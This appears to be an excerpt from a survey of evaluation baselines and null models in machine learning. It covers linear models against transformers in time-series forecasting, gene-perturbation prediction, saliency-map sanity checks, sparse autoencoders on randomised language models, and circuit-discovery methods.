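The simplest baseline, which Zeng and colleagues call Repeat, copies the last observed value across the whole horizon. It did badly on Electricity and Traffic because it ignores the daily cycle. On Exchange-Rate it beat every transformer at every horizon, with an error 45% below FEDformer's at 96 steps and 31% below at 720. It tied with DLinear to three decimals at 96 and 336 steps.

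With Repeat as the baseline and an error of zero as the ceiling, FEDformer's baseline-corrected score on Exchange-Rate at 96 steps is

(0.148 − 0.081) / (0 − 0.081) = −0.83.

On Electricity at the same horizon, the figure is 0.88. Averaging raw errors over the two datasets would hide that, on one of them, the model did worse than using no model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, since the transformers predicted trends from what were probably random movements in the training data.

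### Shuffled inputs and longer windows

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the models used the order of their input. They shuffled the values in the window at random, or swapped its two halves, and measured how much the error rose.

| Dataset | Change to the input | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-Rate | shuffled | 27.3% | −0.1% | 0.1% | −0.1% |
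| Exchange-Rate | halves swapped | 46.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% | −0.2% |
| ETTh1 | shuffled | 81.1% | 73.3% | 56.9% | 2.0% |
| ETTh1 | halves swapped | 4.8% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

(Average rise in MSE over four horizons.)

On Exchange-Rate, the transformers did equally well when the input values were shuffled, so their forecasts can't have depended on which value came last, the one fact that makes Repeat work. The Linear model did use that fact, but even on shuffled input its error at 96 steps was 0.133, lower than FEDformer's 0.161 on the original input.

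The ETTh1 results are weaker evidence against the transformers. FEDformer and Autoformer lost nearly as much accuracy from shuffling as the linear model did, and only Informer seems to have been insensitive to order on both datasets. Swapping the halves probably did little harm because each half of a standard window lasts a whole number of days (48 or 168 hours), so every value stays at the right hour of the day.

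The second diagnostic lengthened the input window from 24 to 720 steps. A model that can extract patterns from past data should improve, or at least not get worse, when it is given more of it. The linear models improved substantially on most datasets, while the transformers' errors mostly stayed level or rose. Exchange-Rate was again an exception, because a longer history did not improve any model's forecasts.

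### Why a weighted sum is enough

Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, proved that a linear layer can forecast any series with a fixed period exactly, provided that the window covers at least one period. If the period is p, the layer copies the value from the same point in the last cycle:

x̂ₙ₊ⱼ = xₙ₋ₚ₊ⱼ, for j = 1 to p,

and repeats the copy for later cycles. Each row of W then contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. This solution is the seasonal-naive forecast, a standard baseline that predicts tomorrow at 3 p.m. from today at 3 p.m. Repeat is another special case, with all the weight on the last value. A linear layer can therefore learn whichever naive forecast suits the data.

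It can also do better than either. Any weighted average of earlier cycles is a solution too, as long as the weights sum to 1. Suppose that every value contains independent noise of variance σ². Copying one cycle gives an expected squared error of 2σ², half from the noise in the copied value and half from the noise in the future one. Averaging k cycles reduces it to

σ²(1 + 1/k).

With hourly data and a daily cycle, a window of 96 steps covers four days and gives 1.25σ², while 336 steps cover 14 days and give 1.07σ². The longer window also covers two weekly cycles. DLinear's learned weights on Traffic peak at daily and weekly intervals.

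In Li and colleagues' simulations, a plain linear layer fitted a sine wave well but a straight-line trend badly. The layer can extend a straight line exactly, for instance with x̂ₙ₊ⱼ = xₙ + j(xₙ − xₙ₋₁), so the failure must come from training. Reversible normalisation (RevIN) largely fixes it. RevIN subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast, so every stretch of a steady trend gives the model the same input. Li and colleagues call a linear layer with RevIN "RLinear". No normalisation helps with movements that don't repeat, and for a random walk the last value is already the best forecast.

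A shared matrix also works less well when series have different periods. If one series repeats every four steps and another every six, copying from four steps back is wrong for the second, but copying from 12 steps back works for both. Li and colleagues proved that a shared solution exists once the window is at least as long as the least common multiple of the periods, but that length grows quickly with more series. In their simulations, the shared layer handled two series and got steadily worse as they added more. Giving every series its own linear layer solved the problem, and on Weather it reduced the 96-step error from 0.175 to 0.146.

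Li and colleagues also tested what the more complex parts of recent models contribute. In four models, they froze the layers that extract features at their random initial values and trained only the rest. On the four ETT datasets, the frozen version had lower error than the fully trained one in 12 of 16 comparisons. Random layers pass on much of the input, and a trained output layer can learn the task from it. An untrained network had done surprisingly well under Zhang and Bowman's probes for a similar reason.

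### A baseline that sees everything

DLinear gets the same information as the transformers but has less capacity. It beat them either because the task needs little capacity or because the transformers used theirs poorly. Its win doesn't suggest that the answers leaked, unlike the success of a hypothesis-only classifier, which gets information that should not be enough to solve the task.

Both were true, to different degrees on different datasets. On Exchange-Rate the transformers were clearly weak, since a rule with no parameters did better with the same input. On Electricity and Traffic the linear models won, but only a method that beat them could show how much improvement was still possible.

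### PatchTST and the size of its lead

Within months of DLinear's release, Nie and colleagues introduced PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each window into overlapping patches of 16 steps and treats each patch as a token, so a window of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens. It processes every series separately with shared weights, as the linear models do, and normalises each window. With the same 336-step window as DLinear, PatchTST had the lower MSE in 30 of 32 settings, tied in one and had the higher MSE in one (ETTh1 at 192 steps).

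PatchTST's margin over the linear model varied widely. At the shortest horizon, PatchTST's error was 31% lower on ILI, 14% lower on Weather and 10% lower on Traffic. At 720 steps, it was 7% lower on Traffic but under 1% lower on Weather and Electricity. PatchTST also improved with longer input windows, so transformers can use a long history.

Most of the gain on Traffic came from processing each series separately, a simplification that the linear models already used. At 96 steps, the version that used patches but mixed all the series together scored 0.595, no better than FEDformer. Processing the series separately without patches gave 0.397, and doing so with patches gave 0.367. DLinear scored 0.410.

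Normalisation explains part of PatchTST's lead elsewhere. The only linear model in Nie and colleagues' comparison was DLinear, which does not normalise its input. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, PatchTST's error was 37% below DLinear's but only 4% below that of NLinear, which does normalise.

| Dataset | NLinear | DLinear | RLinear | PatchTST | TiDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.435 | 0.436 | – | 0.398 | 0.355 |
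| Weather | 0.271 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.254 |
| Electricity | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| ETTh1 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.435 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.448 | 0.325 | 0.331 | 0.360 |
| ETTm1 | 0.375 | 0.369 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.364 |

(MSE at a horizon of 336 steps. TiDE uses a window of 720 steps and the others 336.)

RLinear beat PatchTST in 12 of the 24 settings that Li and colleagues report, tied in one and lost in 11, mainly on Weather and Electricity, which contain many series. With a separate linear layer for each series, RLinear beat PatchTST on Weather at every horizon and roughly matched it on Electricity. Li and colleagues did not test Traffic or ILI, where PatchTST's lead over DLinear was most consistent.

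TiDE, a network of feed-forward layers without attention, further complicates the case for transformers. In *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE*, Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) report an error on Traffic 10.6% below PatchTST's at 720 steps. They conclude that attention may be unnecessary for the periodicity and trends in these benchmarks. But TiDE had a longer input window than PatchTST and also received the hour and the day of the week, which PatchTST did not. On sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, where such extra inputs matter more, TiDE scored 0.611 and PatchTST, which can't use them, scored 0.976 (lower is better). With calendar features as its only extra inputs, TiDE still scored 0.637.

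### Differences smaller than a software bug

Das and colleagues also corrected a bug that many forecasting papers had inherited from Informer's code. The code silently discarded the last batch of test windows if it was incomplete, so the score depended on the batch size. After the correction, PatchTST's error on ETTh2 at 336 steps rose from 0.329 to 0.363. TiDE's ETTh1 and ETTh2 figures in the table above are therefore not strictly comparable with the others. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), an audit of published code, found that RLinear's repository and five newer ones still discard the last batch by default. xPatch's developers keep the bug on purpose to match published baselines, and point readers to separate results without it.

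The gaps between recent models are often much smaller than 0.034. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto show three methods from 2025 that score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. They ask what has really improved when the error falls by 0.003.

Window lengths still differ within single comparisons. *CATS-Linear* (2025) tests its new linear model and PatchTST with 336 input steps, TiDE with 720 and most other models with 96. *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2025) uses 96 steps throughout and reports that its linear model beats large models while using under 1% of their parameters. Equal windows do not necessarily make that comparison fairer, since PatchTST can make use of a longer history than 96 steps. Choosing each model's window on validation data would be fairer.

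Brigato et al. (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the setup or the metric overturned the apparent advantage of newer models. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* traces contradictory results to design choices that researchers dismiss as implementation details. The dispute is therefore no longer about whether transformers can beat a linear layer. PatchTST does so on some datasets, but on most of the others its lead is too small to hold when the protocol changes.

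Linear models also continue to beat transformers outside the standard datasets, though some of these results deserve little weight. Gokhman (2025), in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge*, forecast indoor temperatures from weather and thermostat settings, with an MSE of 0.522 for NLinear and 0.737 for Autoformer. Two other transformers had exactly the same MSE, 1.4371, which suggests that at least one of those runs was faulty.

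### Foundation models and seasonal baselines

Forecasting foundation models train on large collections of time series and forecast new ones without further training. *Noise Titration* (2026) describes the main designs. Chronos converts values into tokens and learns to predict them the way a language model predicts words. TimesFM and Moirai are transformers that take patches of a series as input.

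A linear layer fitted to the target dataset has an advantage over a foundation model that has not been fitted to it, because the linear layer has seen the dataset's training period. The seasonal-naive forecast is a closer match, since it also needs no fitting, only the length of the cycle. Researchers can build it into the metric by dividing a model's error by the seasonal-naive error. If a perfect forecast has zero error, the baseline-corrected score is 1 minus that ratio. However, foundation models can reintroduce leakage. If the pretraining data includes the test series, a model may beat the seasonal baseline partly through memorization.

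Naive forecasts are fairly easy to beat on ordinary data. *TS-Fault* (2026) ranks 21 forecasters on clean data and on the same data with artificial faults. On clean data, the seasonal-naive forecast came 17th with an MSE of 0.905, one place ahead of ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and repeating the last value came 21st with 1.238. In the robustness ranking, repeating the last value rose to fourth, although its error on the faulty data (129.5) was higher than the seasonal-naive forecast's (118.5). A robustness ranking can therefore favour a forecaster that was already poor on clean data.

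### Predicting what happens when genes change

The same question arose in biology, where several deep learning models are meant to predict how raising or lowering the activity of one gene in a cell will change the activity of all the others. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven of these models, including five foundation models pretrained on data from large numbers of single cells.

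In the first test, the models had to predict the effect of activating two genes together. They were trained on the effects of 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then tested on 62 other pairs. The additive baseline used no data from pairs and simply added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If one gene changed a third gene's activity by +0.8 and the other by −0.3, it predicted +0.5. Every deep model had a larger error than the additive baseline.

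The additive baseline assumes that genes never interact, so it can't predict the cases that interest biologists most, where two genes together do more or less than the sum of their effects. A deep model that predicted these cases well could have been worth using despite its higher average error. But none of the deep models identified such interactions better than a second baseline, which predicts that nothing changes.

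The baselines for genes not perturbed in the training data were the average effect of all training perturbations and a small linear model. No deep model consistently beat them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model the foundation models' learned numerical descriptions of genes. These helped only slightly more than random descriptions, while descriptions learned from other perturbation experiments clearly improved the predictions. So there was more to learn about the task, but pretraining on unperturbed cells had provided little of it. Simple supervised methods have also beaten sparse autoencoders, which raises the same doubt about what an elaborate method adds.

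## 2023 to 2025: sparse autoencoders trained on randomised networks

Researchers judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly by whether they can describe what makes its latents fire. A latent that fires on the word "vegetables" is easy to describe, but a network's activations can encode that word without any training, as Zhang and Bowman showed with an untrained LSTM. Good descriptions are therefore evidence of what a network learned only if SAE latents are harder to describe when the network has learned nothing. This kind of comparison came into interpretability through work on image classifiers.

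### Saliency maps of randomised classifiers

A saliency map highlights the pixels that are supposed to matter most for a classifier's answer. The simplest method computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much a small change in each pixel of the image x would change the score S of a class. Gradient × input multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar with an average of gradients. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. GradCAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

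Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that researchers often chose among saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step, because a map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

Gradients and GradCAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomised. Results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the pixel values, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the outline of a bird remained visible after several more blocks of layers were randomised, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. This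 happens because these methods multiply by the input. If a digit stands on a background of zeros, the product is zero there, so the digit shows up even when the gradient is noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant.

Many of the maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues derived the reason for a small network that applies one 3 × 3 filter w, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

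∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, for k and l from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 otherwise. In a uniform region, all units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with random filters too.

### What passing the test is worth

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input to pass the test, so that the digit disappeared from the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels. But *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that maps of random noise, which explain nothing, score very well because two noise maps never resemble each other. It also argues that the test rewards maps for changing even when the randomisation barely affects the network's output.

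Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures with several objects and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. A likely reason is that in a photograph of a single bird, a map that follows the image and a map that follows the network's evidence both highlight the bird, so the photograph can't be used to tell them apart.

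*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result. In its image experiments, all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. Saliency methods can also be tested by removing the pixels they highlight and measuring how much the classifier's score falls, but Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the ranking of methods then depends on what replaces the pixels.

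The test is therefore better at ruling claims out than at confirming them. If a map is the same for trained and random weights, it can't show what the network learned in training.

### Two comparisons that favoured SAEs

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made a similar check in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which introduced SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer. To test whether the SAEs' latents described the model or only its input text, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model.

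Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone has. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automated scores of how well a description fits a latent had also separated the trained model from the random one.

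Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used transformers trained on the written moves of chess and Othello games. The moves don't state where the pieces are, but earlier work had recovered the board from the models' activations with probes. This provides an answer key. For each of 768 chess facts of the type "a white knight is on f3", Karvonen and colleagues find the latent that detects it best and average the results:

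coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(latent i above threshold t, fact g),

where the sum runs over the facts g in the set G, and the maximum is over latents i and thresholds t. F1 again combines precision and recall. A second metric reconstructs the whole board from latents that have a precision of at least 0.95 on separate games.

Neither metric has an obvious chance level. Coverage uses the best of many latents for each fact, which raises the score of any SAE. A latent that always fires also gets a high F1 on any common fact, just as a constant answer does on R-Judge. A randomised network provides a baseline. Heap and colleagues report that the SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights.

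### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger language models. They used transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, whose developers also published the weights from before training. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights inside the network | Vectors for the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
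| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random in the same way, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | random, as above | trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting vectors |
| Control | trained | new random noise at every occurrence |

In the control, a word has no fixed vector. If "file" occurs twice, the network receives two unrelated vectors, so no latent can detect the word.

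For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several depths, with 100 million tokens of text. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiments, k was 32 and each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations.

They then scored 100 random latents from each SAE automatically:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reads passages on which the latent fires strongly and writes a description.
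2. The same model receives the description and new passages with some tokens marked. In some passages the latent really fires on the marked tokens, and in others it doesn't. The model has to judge which passages are marked correctly.

The second step is called fuzzing. Its result is an AUROC, for which guessing gives about 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every depth tested, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction metrics, such as the share of variance the SAE explains, were also broadly more similar between the trained and randomised models than between either of them and the control. The step-0 version differed more from the trained model than the re-randomised ones did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their randomisation preserves the trained size.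 A null model made from starting weights may therefore differ from the trained model for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

The results were similar with a billion training tokens and with other dictionary sizes. Tiny SAEs with two latents per dimension and k = 4, trained on the model with a billion parameters, reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, yet their descriptions scored about as well. The score does respond to some defects, since SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

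Heap and colleagues found larger gaps between trained and randomised versions in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result. Besides model size, the two studies also differ in where they applied SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the units inside the feed-forward block, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries the input tokens' vectors forward. Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because larger SAEs have more specific latents. But the tiny SAEs had similar scores with 32 times fewer latents, which counts against this explanation.

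Heap and colleagues attribute the different result for chess to the data. In language, a concept is often tied to a rare word, but a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare. The metric probably matters too. Suppose a latent fires only right after the move Nf3, and the knight stays on f3 for ten positions. As a detector of "knight on f3", the latent has precision 1 and recall 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. The same latent would get a very high automated score, because "fires after Nf3" describes it perfectly. A latent adds to coverage only if it matches a fact that the network has to compute, but it can get a high automated score for any pattern that a language model can describe.

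### Token entropy

The latents themselves did differ between trained and randomised models. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy of these shares,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its firing spreads over more of them. (The published values appear to be rescaled, since latents that fire on a wide variety of tokens get only about 0.5 to 0.65.)

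In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The control had high entropy throughout.

Heap and colleagues also published scores for individual latents from the largest model, with two random latents for each of eight layers. The average scores by depth follow.

| Version | Score, layers 0 to 12 | Score, layers 16 to 28 | Entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
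|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure averages only eight latents, and the standard error of the scores in the later layers is about 0.04 for the trained and re-randomised models, so the trained model's lower score there is uncertain. A lower score would make sense, though, because a latent for a broad idea is harder to describe than one for a single word. If so, abstraction itself may lower the score.

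The trained model's corrected score in this sample also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85, the control 0.49 and both re-randomised models 0.87. With a ceiling of 1, the trained model's baseline-corrected score is 0.71 against the control and slightly below zero against the re-randomised models.

The trained model differs from the control in having a group of latents with both high entropy and a high score. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, since the control has it too. One latent in this group, in layer 16, fires on numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses. It has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. In the published sample, 4 of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, compared with none of the 32 re-randomised ones. These thresholds were picked after seeing the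 values, so the count illustrates the pattern but does not test it. The full set of 100 latents per SAE is consistent with this pattern. In the randomised models, latents that fired on more kinds of token generally had worse scores. The link was weaker in the trained model, where some latents fired on many kinds of token and still scored well.

Entropy misses learned latents that respond to one word in particular contexts. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts, including one that fires on "the" in mathematical writing. A network has to use the surrounding text to tell these contexts apart, but such a latent has an entropy near zero, just like one that fires on every "the".

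### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for how a random network can produce latents that are easy to describe. The network may preserve sparse structure already present in the text, or it may create such structure itself.

A short calculation supports the first. Suppose that an activation vector is

x = Dz + ε,

where z holds the strengths of many features, only a few of them large at any time, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

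Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The features z are as sparse as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can look for the new directions in the same way as the old ones. A language model's input is extremely sparse, because exactly one token of the vocabulary is present at each position.

Real networks also have non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues created artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, five of them active on average, and passed it through a small feed-forward network with random weights. They trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs, then did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread. SAEs trained on the inputs needed far less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise, but the difference was much smaller for the outputs. The random network had apparently made even the noise look fairly sparse, which supports the second explanation.

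Heap and colleagues leave open whether sparse structure in transformers comes mainly from the input or is created by the layers. For the automated scores, the control suggests that the input matters more. Its layers could have created sparse structure from noise, but any resulting latents were almost impossible to describe. The descriptions work only if each token has a consistent vector. However, the control has trained weights, so feeding the same noise to a re-randomised network would be a more direct test.

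### What the tie shows about the score

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of text, in which case an SAE trained on it may capture something real. This explanation is convincing for many latents. For example, one latent in layer 28 of a re-randomised model fires on the "&" sign, its description mentions the sign, and its score is 1.000. The description is accurate about what the network's activations contain, whereas the active voxels in the dead salmon were noise.

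If we accept this reply, a high score is evidence only that somebody can predict from a description where a latent fires. To be evidence that training produced the latent, the score would have to be higher for trained networks than for random ones, and on the largest Pythia model it was not. The tie isn't evidence that the SAEs found the same things in both networks, since the entropies differ. The metric is insensitive to such differences, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture information from trained models that random ones lack. This differs from the guided backpropagation result, where the explanation itself stayed the same.

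Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with their descriptions. A latent in layer 16 of the fully re-randomised model scored 0.946 with the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", but its five published examples all contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "Parcourez". The judge may have relied on something other than the description, such as similarities among the marked tokens. Giving the judge the same passages with another latent's description would test this.

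Fuzzing and token entropy concern what makes a latent fire, but Bricken and colleagues also examined how a latent affects the model's output. They gave a language model the description of a latent and asked whether the latent makes a particular token more likely to come next. The answers were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for single neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations gets no information about how the rest of the network uses them, so agreement between a latent's description and its effect has to come from the network. A fully randomised model should stay near 50% on this test because its output weights have not learned which words belong together.

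## 2023 to 2026: circuit discovery and causal alignment on randomised networks

A claim about a circuit is stronger than a description of a latent because researchers support it by intervening on the network. This should give some protection against the problem Heap and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, whose latents were as easy to describe in random networks as in trained ones. But a search through many candidate circuits can still find one that works by chance, and a flexible enough mapping between a network and an algorithm can make the two match under almost any intervention.

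### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) can do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". An MLP in the first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The circuit is known because the compiler assigned each step to a specific component.

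Compiled weights are mostly zero, unlike trained ones. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, therefore trains a new transformer to implement the same circuit as the compiled one. The training copies activations from one run into another, rewards the new network for responding as the compiled one does, and penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks.

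The circuits in InterpBench's 84 program-based cases are small, with between one and ten components each and 163 in total. The cases are also skewed towards programs that this kind of training can fit. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) put 30 further programs through the same procedure in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

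### Two ways to score a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are routes through the residual stream from one component's output to a later component's input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tests the edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the model's output barely changes. On a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Chance can't explain this overlap, because even if the circuit found by hand had 1,000 edges, only about two of 68 randomly chosen edges would be in it on average.

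If the true circuit is known, researchers can score a method by the edges it finds. Many methods rank the edges, and the usual metric is again AUROC, here the probability that a random circuit edge ranks above a random other edge. The alternative is faithfulness, which needs no answer key. Researchers keep the clean values on the circuit's edges, corrupt all the others, and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. A common version is

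faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all edges corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(all edges corrupted)),

where m is a measure of performance on the task. This is a baseline-corrected score, with the fully corrupted model as the baseline and the intact model as the ceiling.

Methods that find the true edges equally well can still differ in faithfulness. Tan and colleagues compared their own method, which learns from known circuits, with subnetwork probing, which looks for a small set of edges that preserves the output. The two methods found the true edges about equally well (average precision 0.489 and 0.509). But the average shortfall from perfect faithfulness, over a range of circuit sizes, was 0.179 for their own method and 0.047 for subnetwork probing. A subgraph can therefore preserve the behaviour while missing many edges of the circuit that the benchmark's makers built in.

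### Random circuits and reset networks

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria for a circuit into statistical tests of whether it preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits they examined, the synthetic ones came close to the ideal, while those discovered in ordinary transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

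The simplest null for such a test is a random circuit of the same size. If a researcher draws B of them and b are at least as faithful as the proposed circuit, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1),

so 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05. This is a low bar, however, because most random subgraphs don't connect the input to the output. In a graph with 262 edges, a random set of 15 contains both edges of a given two-step path only 0.3% of the time. Like Petersen's random graphs in causal discovery, random circuits show that a method beats guessing and little more.

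A harder null is to rerun the whole search on a randomised network, which accounts for everything the search can achieve by trying many candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends nulls of this kind and lists milder versions, such as redrawing the weights of a single block or using a partially trained checkpoint. Faithfulness scores are comparable only at equal circuit size, because faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's own output, and the complete graph always does this perfectly, even in a randomised network.

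In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, was trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR without error and, on average, 536 consistent ways of reading each sub-network's units as logic gates. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the exhaustive search also finds many incompatible explanations in random networks.

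This is less surprising given that XOR has only four possible inputs. A sub-network that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16, so a search through 1,000 such sub-networks would find about 60 perfect ones. As with the salmon's voxels, correcting for the number of candidates would account for these chance hits. It would not reduce the trained network's 85 circuits to one, because all of them really do compute XOR.

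### Swapping a variable between two runs

Another approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Suppose the task is to take two pairs of items and answer yes if both pairs are equal or neither is, and no otherwise. A candidate algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. For the base input (5, 5, 2, 7), only the first pair is equal, so the answer is no. For the source input (1, 4, 3, 3), the first pair is unequal. If we replace the base's first-pair result with the source's, both pairs count as unequal and the answer becomes yes.

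An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network. The researcher runs the network on the source input, records the activations that are supposed to hold "first pair equal", and pastes them into a run on the base input. If the network then outputs "yes", its output matches the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs match.

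A variable rarely sits in a fixed set of neurons, so researchers first transform the activations h with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed coordinates and transform back:

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source) ).

Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains φ to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's. It normally restricts φ to linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations.

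### Why an unrestricted map is empty

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output.

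The first assumption also appears in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes. If the activations identify the input, φ can act as a lookup table, computing "first pair equal" from the input's identity and storing the result in the coordinates reserved for it. After the swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no ordinary input produces. φ⁻¹ can then map this combination to any activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map thus performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer.

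The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They trained maps built from reversible neural networks and measured IIA on held-out examples. For the matching task, they used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA before that network had been trained, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

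They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on prompts such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", which a model should complete with "Ann". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With non-linear maps, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower for the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

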